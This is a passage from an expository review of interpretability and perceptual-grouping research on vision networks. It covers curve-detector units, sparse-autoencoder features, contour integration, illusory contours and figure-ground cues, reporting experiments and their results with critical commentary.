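Visualisation is more convincing when researchers test the hypothesis it suggests on other images. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this in *Curve Detectors* with the ten curve units in InceptionV1, the family of rotated copies described earlier. Images optimised for these units always showed curves, even with a diversity term. Because a unit might behave differently when it was less active, the researchers also examined photographs across its whole range of activity.

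Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand for one unit, without seeing how strongly each activated it. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weaker activations often came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's average activity. The researchers attributed much of the rest to noise and to subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. This is plausible, but the unit may also respond to other features.

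Photographs contain few clear curves and vary in other ways too, so the researchers drew artificial curves and systematically varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. The unit responded less as the curve turned away from the preferred orientation, and another unit in the family responded more. The units kept responding across a wide range of radii and when the colour changed.

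The units that preferred curves also responded weakly to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with a suitable orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. The response rose further as they rounded the angles into curves.

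The angle experiment shows that the unit is sensitive to how small edges are arranged, but this need not involve a separate representation of the relation between them. Before the threshold step, the unit's activity is a weighted sum, and a sum such as b1 + t2 already depends on which part is in which cell. Subtracting 1.5 and setting negative results to zero gives

max(0, b1 + t2 − 1.5),

which is 0.5 for the beak and tail together and 0 for either alone. A weighted sum with a threshold can therefore produce the interaction that distinguished the arrangement model from b1 + t2.

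In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers built artificial curve units by hand, using what they had learned from the weights. These units responded to the synthetic curves much as the learned ones did. This supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than a picture could, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not reproduce the responses across so many orientations and radii.

Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of the synthetic curves sometimes altered the units' responses by several standard deviations. The units are therefore less stable than the smooth curves in their optimised images might suggest.

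### From single units to dictionary features

Some units respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. To separate such mixtures, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the activity of many units as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a common version, an activity vector h becomes

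z = ReLU(W_e(h − b)),

where ReLU is the same threshold step as in a CNN and each entry of z is the strength of one feature. A second set of weights reconstructs h from z. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at or near zero.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of the network that Cammarata and colleagues had studied. The original curve units left gaps between some orientations. The dictionary contained additional curve features that filled gaps, and the researchers confirmed these features' preferred orientations with the same kind of synthetic curves. The method also separated some mixed units into cleaner features.

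Researchers can visualise a dictionary feature by activation maximisation, as in *SALVE*, or by collecting the images that activate it most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that whole images were often uninformative for early features, which might respond to a single patch, so it displayed the most active patches instead. Showing only patches makes a small pattern easier to see but removes much of the context needed to judge how it relates to other parts of the image.

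Dictionaries do not always divide images the way people would. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found some features that matched recognisable parts of aircraft and others that mixed several patterns or had only a rough location. For DINOv2, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that standard dictionaries split concepts such as grass or a staircase into scattered fragments. Standard training treats each patch separately. Adding a term for spatial organisation produced more coherent features, which suggests that some of the fragmentation came from the dictionary method and not from the network. However, a feature that covers a coherent region does not by itself show that the network represents relations between parts.

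Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, come closer to addressing how parts combine. In a CLIP vision transformer, they found features that were most active at patches far from the evidence that caused the activity. Attention makes this possible. They used attribution methods, which work like saliency maps for a single feature, to find the patches responsible. Inserting those patches into a blank image restored the feature's activity better than inserting the patches where the feature had been most active.

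One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, and Han and colleagues describe it as a "roaring face" feature. Another, which they named "despair", required both spilled pills and a frowning face. By their manual count, about 14% of the features they checked in layer 22 had this kind of mismatch between where the feature activated and what made it activate, while such features were rare in early layers.

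These features depend on combinations of parts, but the experiments do not show that they depend on how the parts are arranged. They might work like the toy model (b1 + b2) × (t1 + t2), which responds to the two parts in either order. Inserting patches at their original positions cannot distinguish such a model from one that responds only when the eyes are above the nose. Moving the eyes below the nose, while keeping both visible, would be a better test.

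Researchers can also search a dictionary for features that represent a relation. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) does this with images of construction sites. It ranks features by how well each identifies a worker, an excavator or the spatial relation between them, then tests them on new images. A feature that identifies the relation might respond only to the presence of both objects, so the new images need to show the same worker and excavator in different positions.

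## Joining contours and completing shapes

To represent how an object's parts are arranged, a visual system has to work out which pieces of edge belong to the same part. When a duck swims behind reeds, the reeds break its outline into fragments, yet people still see the outline as continuous. Psychologists have measured when people join fragments, so researchers can test whether networks follow the same rules.

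### How people join fragments

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century proposed several principles of perceptual grouping. They held that people group elements that are close together (proximity) or that lie along a smooth curve (good continuation), and that people tend to see fragments that almost surround a region as the outline of a complete shape (closure).

At first, these principles only described what people reported seeing. Field, Hayes and Hess (1993) devised a task to measure good continuation. They filled displays with small striped patches called Gabor elements, spaced so widely that a single neuron in the early visual cortex was unlikely to respond to more than one. People viewed the displays in pairs and had to say which one contained a winding path of aligned elements among others that pointed in random directions.

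People found the path reliably if neighbouring elements differed in orientation by no more than about 30°. They could find it even when the gaps between elements were much larger than the elements. Performance fell significantly when the elements were at right angles to the path instead of pointing along it.

Field and colleagues summarised these conditions as an association field, which specifies the positions and orientations at which a second element can join the first. Joining depends on how position and orientation are related. Suppose the first element is horizontal and the second lies to its right, 10° above the horizontal. A circular arc that runs along the first element and through the second turns by 20° between them, so the second element should tilt upwards by 20°. If it tilts downwards by 20° instead, the distance and the difference in orientation are the same, but no smooth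 curve fits both elements.

The 30° limit may be partly due to the crowded displays. Orientations repeat every 180°, so a randomly oriented element has a one in three chance of being within 30° of its neighbour's orientation, and a two in three chance of being within 60°. A visual system that accepted larger differences would join many more background elements by accident. Experiments without a background of random elements have found strong associations between elements that differ by well over 30°.

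Joining fragments is also different from seeing a contour in the gaps between them. People can link Gabor elements into a path without seeing lines that connect them. According to *Path Integration Reflects an Intermediate Representation in Contour Perception*, clear illusory contours appear between the elements if their centres match the background. The paper treats linking elements and seeing illusory contours as separate processes, so a network might have one ability without the other.

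### Illusory contours in networks

Completing a shape can matter for ordinary recognition. *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph of a lion behind thin cage bars. The CNN VGG-19 gave the label "lion" a probability of 0.777. Adding four wider bars reduced that probability to 0.002.

Their main experiment used the Kanizsa square, four black discs that each have a wedge missing. The wedges face inwards, and people see a square whose edges run across the blank space between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the sides of the square seem to bulge outwards ("fat") or inwards ("thin"). Gold and colleagues (2000) had asked people to judge these shapes in random visual noise. Noise in the blank gaps influenced people's answers, as it would if they saw an edge there.

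Baker and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet to make the same judgement, using 22,000 images in which real lines connected the discs. They then tested it on 100,000 noisy images with the lines and 100,000 without, and measured how strongly the noise at each pixel correlated with the output. Noise around the discs affected the output in both sets, but noise along the paths of the lines affected it only when the lines were present. They concluded that the network judged the orientation of the discs and did not fill in the gaps between them.

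Been Kim and colleagues (2021) reported evidence that networks trained on natural scenes complete shapes. They compared a network's activity for complete triangles, for three corners aligned to suggest a triangle, and for the same corners in disorder. The aligned corners produced activity more like that for the complete triangle than the disordered corners did. Pang and colleagues object in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) that this evidence is indirect because it does not show which features made the activity similar. The aligned corners have the same orientations as the corners of the complete triangle, so a network that detected only corners could produce the same result.

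The two findings may be compatible because Baker and colleagues measured which pixels affected an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured how similar two patterns of activity were. A network that responds to corners and discs but never fills in a gap could pass the similarity test and fail the noise test. The noise test is also limited. The discs alone were enough to give the right answer, so an earlier layer might have represented the missing edge without the retrained layer using it.

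Other studies added to the disagreement. Biscione and Bowers (2023) reported mixed evidence for Gestalt grouping in networks. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022) criticises retraining networks on simple two-way choices, because success or failure there may reveal little about tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. It uses an illusion in which two sets of parallel lines meet out of step, and people see an edge along the boundary where none is drawn. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) cites Fan and colleagues' finding that existing CNNs and transformers could not perceive illusory contours. It presents a network with feedback connections as the first to do significantly better on abutting gratings.

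### Recurrent networks and the Pathfinder task

Many researchers expected CNNs to have difficulty joining fragments because of how the brain seems to do it. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to aligned fragments, and the traditional explanation is that horizontal connections link neurons within this area. A standard CNN has no such connections, and activity passes only forward from each layer to the next.

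The Pathfinder task tests this idea. An image contains several dashed curves and two dots, and the network has to decide whether one curve connects the dots. The dashes all look alike, so the network must trace a curve across the image. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), Linsley and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary CNNs struggled to learn to join line segments across an image. A recurrent network, whose units repeatedly exchanged signals within a layer, learned to do it.

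This result shows that horizontal connections help, but not that they are necessary. It also comes from networks trained on the task, whereas the Kanizsa experiments tested networks that had learned their features from ordinary photographs.

### Same-different judgements

Deciding whether two shapes are the same also seems to require grouping, because the network has to separate each shape from the rest of the image before comparing them. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that the answer depends on how descriptions of the two objects are related, not on either description alone.

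Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained CNNs on two tasks using the same images, which contained small square patterns of black and white cells. In one task, the network judged whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and it quickly approached 100% accuracy. In the other, it judged whether two patterns were identical. When the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the training runs on this task never rose above chance, even after 20 million images.

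The type of variation that made the task harder suggests how the CNNs solved the easier versions. Ricci and colleagues propose that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative region in which identical patterns cancel out. Each template works only for patterns separated by a particular distance and direction. Widening the images from 30 to 180 pixels increases the number of possible offsets between two four-cell-wide patterns from about 2,800 to 125,000, so a network would need far more templates.

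Making the patterns larger did not cause similar difficulty. Increasing their width from three cells to seven raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion, but a subtraction template works without storing any particular pattern. The results therefore fit the use of such a template better than they fit the CNNs memorising individual patterns.

In follow-up work, the difficulty disappeared when the researchers put each item in a separate input channel. *SpatialSim* describes this as a network that received each shape separately, and notes that the follow-up study linked it to perceptual grouping in people. The result suggests that comparing the shapes was fairly easy once they were separated. It does not show that the network could have separated them, since the researchers did that.

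Funke and colleagues note in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that others cited this research for the broader claim that feedforward networks cannot learn same-different relations. Later results count against that claim. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that pretrained ResNets and ViTs, after further training on the task, could tell whether new objects of the kind they had trained on were the same or different.

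It is less certain whether they learn a general relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that Puebla and Bowers (2022) found much lower accuracy when the test images looked substantially different from the training images. According to the 2025 paper's title, convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones more easily.

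### What a feedforward network can learn to join

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, gave networks displays like those of Field and colleagues. Each display contained 256 Gabor elements. In half of the displays, 12 elements lined up along a path. In the matching displays, those 12 elements had the same positions but random orientations. For most networks, they used linear probes to tell the two kinds of display apart. They also fine-tuned AlexNet, adjusting all its weights to detect the paths.

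| Network | Weights adjusted for the path task | Best accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, random weights | None | Under 60% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | None | 68% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | None | About 69% |
| ViT, pretrained | None | 58% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | All | 94.3% |

AlexNet has no horizontal or feedback connections, so these are not necessary for detecting the paths. The researchers still had to check that the fine-tuned network was joining the elements, because it might have been responding to nearby elements with similar orientations, whether or not they lined up.

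To test this, they moved each element on the path sideways by up to 8 pixels, about half the width of an element. This hardly changed the distances between neighbours or their orientations, but it disrupted their alignment. Accuracy fell as the shifts grew and was close to chance at 8 pixels, so the network did rely on alignment.

Doshi and colleagues also built versions of AlexNet with smaller receptive fields. In the standard network, each unit in the fifth convolutional layer receives input from 195 by 195 pixels, and fine-tuning from that layer gave 88.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.7% with receptive fields of 33 pixels and to 52.3% with 11 pixels. Giving the networks with the smallest fields a later layer that covered the whole image did little to help, because the features it received could each contain at most one element. The networks seem to need to combine elements gradually,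 over larger and larger regions.

The network could succeed at this task without following the rule people use. The researchers asked people to find paths that turned by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° from one element to the next. The 78 participants whose answers they analysed did worse as the turns became sharper. An AlexNet fine-tuned on a wide range of curves did not show this decline, and it found the most sharply curved paths better than people did. Across 1,000 pairs of displays, its responses had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's accuracy.

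The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers fine-tuned the network only on paths with turns of about 20°. They estimated that the highest possible correlation was 0.79, given the variation in people's answers. Fine-tuning on turns of 75° gave a correlation of −0.63. The same architecture can learn to join elements much as people do or very differently, depending on which curves it trains on. Doshi and colleagues think that something in human vision favours gentle curves, and that standard training on photographs does not supply it. They do not suggest that people learn from such displays.

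### Recognising fragmented objects

Lonnqvist and colleagues tested whether joining contours helps with recognising objects. They traced the outlines of everyday objects with either short line segments, which pointed along the outline, or dots, which had no direction. Each picture used between 12% and 100% of the fragments that could fit without overlapping. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

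People were still right half the time with only 35% of the fragments. The researchers compared people's performance with that of 528 pretrained networks. For networks with ImageNet labels, they translated the labels into the 12 categories. They also trained a linear classifier on each network's activity, using 120 other fragmented images at each level. The accuracies below come from the lines they fitted to the combined results for dots and segments.

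| Observer | 12% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 83% |
| Networks with an added classifier | 25% | 44% |
| Networks using their own labels | 7% | 15% |

Most networks gained much less from additional fragments than people did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, came close to human accuracy without an added classifier. Across 1,038 networks, including ones the researchers had trained themselves, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of training images. Only networks trained on billions of images began to approach human performance.

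People recognised objects better from segments than from dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference integration bias, so someone who scores 60% with segments and 50% with dots has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. Networks also showed this bias, but it was usually smaller. It was larger in networks trained on more images and in those with higher overall accuracy, and the researchers concluded that networks learn from large amounts of data to join contours.

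This conclusion is plausible, but the measure has two weaknesses. A network that guesses in both conditions has an integration bias of zero, so some correlation between the bias and accuracy is almost inevitable. Segments also give a network more information than dots even if it never joins them, because each segment shows the local direction of the outline. Shifting the segments sideways, as Doshi and colleagues did with Gabor elements, would keep those directions but disrupt their alignment.

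Lonnqvist and colleagues also added fragmented images to the training of a small ResNet. The network developed a stronger shape bias than the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised images, but became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures. Training with dots alone also raised shape bias above the ResNet-50's. The gain may therefore have come from training on images without texture rather than from joining segments by their direction.

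### Continuity inside vision transformers

Doshi and colleagues examined only the classification token, so the ViT's 58% on the path task doesn't show that vision transformers hardly represent continuity. The information might be in the patch tokens. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) examined these tokens in seven pretrained ViTs.

They made images with two identical blobs close together, so that neither colour nor shape could show which patches belonged to which blob. For two patches with activity vectors x and y, a probe calculated the probability that they belonged to the same blob,

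σ(xWyᵀ + b),

where training sets W and b, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on intact blobs. They then tested it on new blobs and on scrambled versions, in which they had either rotated each patch or shuffled the patches within a blob. They did the same with open curves. The table gives the best accuracy for four of the ViTs, with the easier kind of scrambling in each case.

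| ViT | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs | Intact curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

All seven ViTs did better with intact shapes than with scrambled ones, but were still far above chance with the scrambled ones. Continuity was therefore only one of the cues they used, probably along with proximity. Some of the difference may also have come from the scrambled shapes being unfamiliar, because the probes were trained only on intact shapes.

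In a second experiment, Tartaglini and Lepori slid one patch of a blob's outline out of line with its neighbours and measured how much the neighbouring patches attended to it. For comparison, they rotated the patch, which kept the same pixels but broke the curve. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded much more strongly when the outline was continuous, and their response declined steadily as the patch moved out of line. Largely the same heads did this with blobs, open curves and photographed objects (average correlation 0.66).

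When Tartaglini and Lepori disabled the five most sensitive heads before a given layer, the probe's accuracy usually fell more for intact shapes than for scrambled ones. The main comparison shows the layer with the largest difference in each network, which may make the effect look more consistent than it is. In at least one layer of each ViT, disabling these heads typically had a more selective effect than disabling random ones, but they consider the result preliminary. It also concerns only what a probe can decode, not how the ViTs classify objects.

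### Filling in missing contours

*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses masked autoencoders, which train by predicting hidden patches of an image. These networks fill gaps in an image with their predictions, so researchers can observe completion without training the networks on a special task.

Several effects resembled human grouping. The network usually drew a clearer connection between two line segments on either side of a gap if they lined up than if one was offset. It also drew boundaries between the discs of a Kanizsa square. In a symmetrical pattern of dots, it filled in a hidden dot, and moving the matching dot on the other side moved the filled-in dot too. Rotating distant segments of a contour changed what the network drew even though the segments next to the gap stayed the same, so its predictions depended on more than nearby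 edges.

The evidence for closure was weaker. Li and colleagues cut as many as 12 more gaps in a contour, far from the hidden part. The network still completed the hidden part, and the completion did not steadily weaken as the number of gaps grew. They acknowledge that this test does not separate closure from other effects, such as how much of the contour remains.

To examine the influence of training images, they then trained two copies of the same network further, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on texforms, which are versions of the photographs that keep much of the texture and some coarse form but disrupt the objects' overall structure. On Kanizsa figures, a score that rewards complete and accurate boundaries was 0.52 after training on photographs and 0.26 after training on texforms.

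Another test put good continuation in conflict with symmetry. The researchers hid one arm of a cross, which the network could complete either by drawing a straight edge across the gap or by restoring the arm. They did the same with a circle that had rounded lobes. The table gives the average squared pixel error between the network's drawing and each completion, where a lower error means a closer match.

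| Shape | Training | Error for local continuation | Error for symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Cross | More photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Cross | Texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |
| Lobed circle | Original | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Lobed circle | More photographs | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Lobed circle | Texforms | 0.022 | 0.122 |

After training on texforms, the network matched the local completion of the cross almost exactly. It could therefore still draw a clean edge, but it relied less on the overall shape. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give different values.

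People and the original network may complete the cross differently. The network strongly preferred symmetry, whereas Baker and colleagues cite evidence that local completion is the more basic process in human vision, although people also use the overall shape. Li and colleagues did not test people, so researchers would need to ask people to complete the same figures to find out whether the difference is real.

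Disabling attention heads in the part of the network that draws the missing pixels suggested that joining segments and completing Kanizsa figures might use different mechanisms. The 16 heads that mattered most for the accuracy of Kanizsa boundaries included none of the 16 that mattered most for joining segments. But with 128 heads in total, two random sets of 16 would share just two on average. The tasks also used different images and measures, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have found separate heads for each Gestalt principle.

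### Telling the possible differences apart

If a network fails to find a path of Gabor elements, it may be unable to join them, or it may need training to do so. A network that succeeds may still join them by a different rule than people use. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by both fine-tuning the network and transforming the path.

| Possible difference from people | Test | Expected result |
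|---|---|---|
| The network cannot join the elements | Fine-tune all the weights on aligned and misaligned paths | Accuracy stays near chance |
| It can learn to, but does not by default | Compare probes on the frozen network with the fine-tuned network, then shift the elements sideways | Only the fine-tuned network does well, and the shifts remove its advantage |
| It joins them by another rule | Vary the angle, spacing and alignment separately, and show people the same displays | Accuracy changes differently for the network and for people |

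Inability is the hardest of these to establish, because a network that fails might succeed with different training. Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of VGG-19 on another grouping task, and only about two clearly showed the human pattern. A failure is stronger evidence of inability if the architecture explains it, as with the networks whose receptive fields were too small to contain two elements.

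Testing for closure requires a separate transformation, because closed outlines usually contain well-aligned fragments too. Twelve equally spaced segments that each turn 30° to the left form a closed ring, since 12 × 30° = 360°. If the second half of the turns go to the right instead, the segments form an open S-shaped curve. Neighbouring segments keep the same spacing and the same angle between them, so good continuation and proximity are almost unchanged. If a network detects the ring more easily than the curve, and the curve's extent and changes of direction do not explain the difference, the network is sensitive to closure.

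## Separating figures from background and grouping objects

Joining fragments into a contour doesn't determine which side of the contour the object is on. The line between a duck and the water borders both regions, yet people see it as the edge of the duck. Psychologists call this figure-ground assignment. The region the contour belongs to is the figure, and the other region, the ground, looks shapeless near the contour and seems to continue behind the figure. Peterson (2026) illustrates this in *Gestalt Perception* with Rubin's picture, which people see as either a black vase or two white faces in profile.

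The assignment of figure and background also affects which parts an object has. A curve that bulges out of the vase is a dent in the face beside it. If the visual system divides outlines at deep concavities, as some experiments on human shape perception suggest, the vase and the faces have different parts even though they share a contour.

### The cues people use

The four properties below make a region more likely to look like the figure. *Gestalt Perception* describes the first three, and *Directional organization and shape formation* includes all four among the principles that Rubin discovered.

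- **Surroundedness:** another region encloses it on all sides.
- **Convexity:** its edges bulge outwards.
- **Symmetry:** its two sides mirror each other.
- **Parallelism:** its two edges run parallel, as in a stripe.

A region is also more likely to be seen as the figure if it is small. Peterson notes that a large majority of observers report seeing such displays as the cues predict, and that memories of familiar objects also influence which region they see as the figure. The cues occur in natural scenes as well, so a network trained on photographs could learn them.

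Photographs alone can't show which cues a network has learned for separating figures from background, because these cues usually occur together, as shape and texture do. For example, a photographed duck is often near the centre of the image, smaller than its background and surrounded by it.

### Testing 25 vision transformers one cue at a time

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the cues by training probes on photographs and then changing the images. The researchers used 25 pretrained ViTs and a collection of photographs that each show one dominant object. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to calculate the probability that a patch belonged to the figure,

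σ(w·f + b),

where f is the patch's activity vector and σ is the same function as in the probe for blobs. They left out patches that contained both figure and ground. For each ViT, they chose the layer whose probe did best on separate photographs, and then applied that probe to the altered images without retraining it.

One set of altered images kept the outline of each photographed object but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. A probe that depended on the original textures should fail on these images. Some versions also split the object into two differently filled pieces, so that it no longer had a single texture.

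Four further sets isolated individual cues:

- For surroundedness, a random shape lay entirely inside the background. It was sometimes small and away from the centre, and sometimes covered more than half of the image.
- For convexity, a single curved line divided the image, so that one side bulged into the other. The bulging side was the smaller one in half of the images and the larger one in the rest.
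- For parallelism, a winding stripe of constant width crossed the image.
- For symmetry, wavy lines divided the image into columns, some with mirror-symmetric edges.

The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes classified correctly. The simple rules used either a patch's position alone or a region chosen by its area or closeness to the centre. The rules based on regions received a perfect map of the regions, which the ViTs did not.

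| Test images | Probes trained on photographs, worst to best ViT | Best simple rule | Probes trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2% | 92.4% | – |
| Replaced textures | 85.8–98.6% | 94.4% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Surroundedness | 78.7–98.6% | 72.1% | 96.7–99.9% |
| Convexity | 55.5–73.0% | 55.0% | 87.9–97.7% |
| Parallelism | 49.8–65.2% | 62.7% | 78.4–91.8% |
| Symmetry | 50.1–56.7% | 52.3% | 60.7–81.8% |

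Most of the probes remained accurate on the new textures. The best, for a large version of the transformer BEiT-3, was as accurate as on photographs. ViTs trained to label objects, except the two versions of DeiT-III, generally lost more accuracy, especially on plain colours. These results show that texture is not necessary for finding the figure, but they do not show that the ViTs used shape. A network that separated the textures and then chose a region by its area could have scored 94.4%, and nine of the 25 ViTs scored lower.

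The surroundedness test is more convincing because all 25 ViTs beat every simple rule. However, the background was the only region that touched the edge of the image, so a network could succeed by treating whatever reaches the edge as background. That rule is useful for photographs, but it is simpler than recognising that one region encloses another. Shapes that enclose a region of their own, such as rings, could help distinguish the two strategies.

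The study also describes the influence of convexity as strong, but its results show a much weaker effect. The best ViT classified 73.0% of patches correctly, and the worst ViT was only half a percentage point above the best simple rule. The probes were also often confident when they were wrong. Cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes, is 0.693 if every prediction is a probability of 50%. Only one of the 25 probes scored lower on the convexity images, at 0.683. Some of the overconfidence may come from applying the probes to unfamiliar images, but convexity was clearly a less reliable guide for them than surroundedness.

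For parallelism, only two ViTs did better than a rule based on area, so such a rule could explain most of the apparent preference for stripes. The researchers point out that later layers of some ViTs favoured the stripes more strongly than the layers chosen using photographs did, which counts against the simple rules in those cases. They found no clear preference for symmetry, and note that psychologists disagree about how much symmetry influences people.

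Probes trained on the convexity images classified at least 87.9% of patches correctly (last column of the table), so the ViTs' activity did contain information about which side bulged. The probes trained on photographs made little use of it. This suggests that the results were weak because convexity, parallelism and symmetry are less closely tied to the distinction between figure and ground in these networks, not because the networks can't detect them.

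Probes on the early layers did fairly well on photographs but were close to chance on the altered images, so they had probably learned superficial features that happen to accompany objects. Information about the figure was usually easiest to read from the middle layers. Large ViTs did better than medium-sized ones on photographs, on images with replaced textures, and on tests of surroundedness and parallelism.

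The researchers did not show these images to people, so the results establish only a broad similarity to the human cues. The results also do not show what the ViTs use the information for. A network might separate an object from its background by shape and still label it by texture, so the findings do not settle the dispute about texture bias.

### Changing a preference for convex shapes

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) went beyond probing by changing the activity inside BEiT, a ViT trained to predict hidden patches. BEiT predicts each patch by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes, which software can turn back into pixels.

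Arnold and Gröbner made 10,000 images of black darts on a white background. A dart is a four-sided shape like an arrowhead, with a notch at the back. If S is the dart and H(S) is its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it, the notch is

M = H(S) \ S,

the part of the hull that lies outside the dart. The researchers hid the patches covering the notch. BEiT could fill them with white, which would preserve the dart, or with black, which would turn it into a triangle. It reliably favoured the triangle.

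Each attention head in a transformer adds its output to a running total for every patch. To find where this preference came from, they calculated how much each head raised the score for black codes compared with white ones. A head that added 0.5 to the black score and 0.2 to the white score, for example, would contribute 0.3 towards the triangle. The running total favoured neither completion until the last layer, where it moved towards the triangle. One head in the first layer pushed slightly but consistently towards the triangle, while a head in a later layer pushed towards the notch.

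The researchers then multiplied the output of the first-layer head by 0.3 and left the rest of the network unchanged. BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle towards the notch, and in their example it drew the dart correctly. This intervention shows that the completed shape depended on that head, whereas a probe could have shown only that the head's activity carried information about convexity.

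It is less certain that the head represents convexity. Because all the darts were black, a general tendency to fill gaps with black would also produce triangles. White darts on a black background would test this. Scaling other first-layer heads by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to this one. Filling a notch also differs from deciding which of two regions a contour belongs to, since the dart is the figure whether or not the notch is filled. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they studied only one network and used only artificial shapes.

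### Deciding whether two points are on the same object

When a scene contains several objects, such as two overlapping ducks, a network has to separate them from each other as well as from the background. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* reports that a probe could predict with over 90% accuracy whether two patches belonged to the same object. This information was much weaker in ViTs trained on ImageNet labels than in DINO, CLIP and masked autoencoders. Removing it from the networks' activity made them perform worse, so they seem to use it.

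*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on this kind of judgement. 72 students looked at photographs with two dots on them and judged whether the dots were on the same object. One dot was always at the centre, where the students had to keep looking, and the other was either near it or far from it. There were 255 photographs with four positions for the second dot in each, giving 1,020 different trials.

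The students were right 90% of the time, so the researchers used reaction times to measure how difficult each judgement was. The students answered faster when both dots were on the same object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

For each of nine networks, Adeli and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the average reaction time from the last layer's activity vectors at the two dots. They tested the predictions on trials left out of the training, then divided the rank correlation between predicted and actual times by 0.42, the correlation between the average times of two halves of the students. In a separate test, another small network used the same vectors to predict whether the dots were on the same object.

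| Network | Training | Same-or-different accuracy | Reaction-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | Images without labels | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT | Images without labels | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt (CNN) | Imitating a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| Masked autoencoder ViT | Images without labels | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| ViT | ImageNet labels | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | ImageNet labels | 60.0% | 0.47 |

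The best network, the DINOv3 ViT, also reproduced the students' advantage for dots on the same object and the effect of distance. Its score of 0.83 probably understates the gap between it and a perfect model. The correlation of 0.42 is between two sets of average times that both contain random variation. A perfect model would have no such variation of its own, so its correlation could exceed 0.42. If the random variation in the two halves is independent, the highest possible correlation with one half is about √0.42, or 0.65. The DINOv3 ViT's correlation was 0.348, which is 54% of that.

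The comparison may also be unfair to the networks trained on labels, because it used only their last layers. The figure-ground study found that the relevant information was usually strongest in the middle layers and sometimes declined later. A supervised ViT might group patches well in its middle layers and lose this information in the later layers that produce the label.

Adeli and colleagues found that in networks that predicted reaction times better, patches on the same object had more similar activity vectors. They therefore took networks trained on labels and retrained the last block of layers to match DINOv3's table of similarities between patches. (They call this table a Gram matrix, but unlike the one used in style transfer, it compares positions, not channels.) The reaction-time scores of two supervised ViTs rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Training the ViTs to match DINOv3's classification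 token instead did not improve the scores. This suggests that the improvement came from matching the similarities between patches rather than from imitating a better network in general.

The similarities might still partly reflect object categories. If all duck patches have similar vectors, a network can separate a duck from a boat without distinguishing one duck from another. People took longer when a scene contained several objects of the same kind, so analyzing these scenes separately would rigorously test whether the networks group by object.

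### What activation pictures can show

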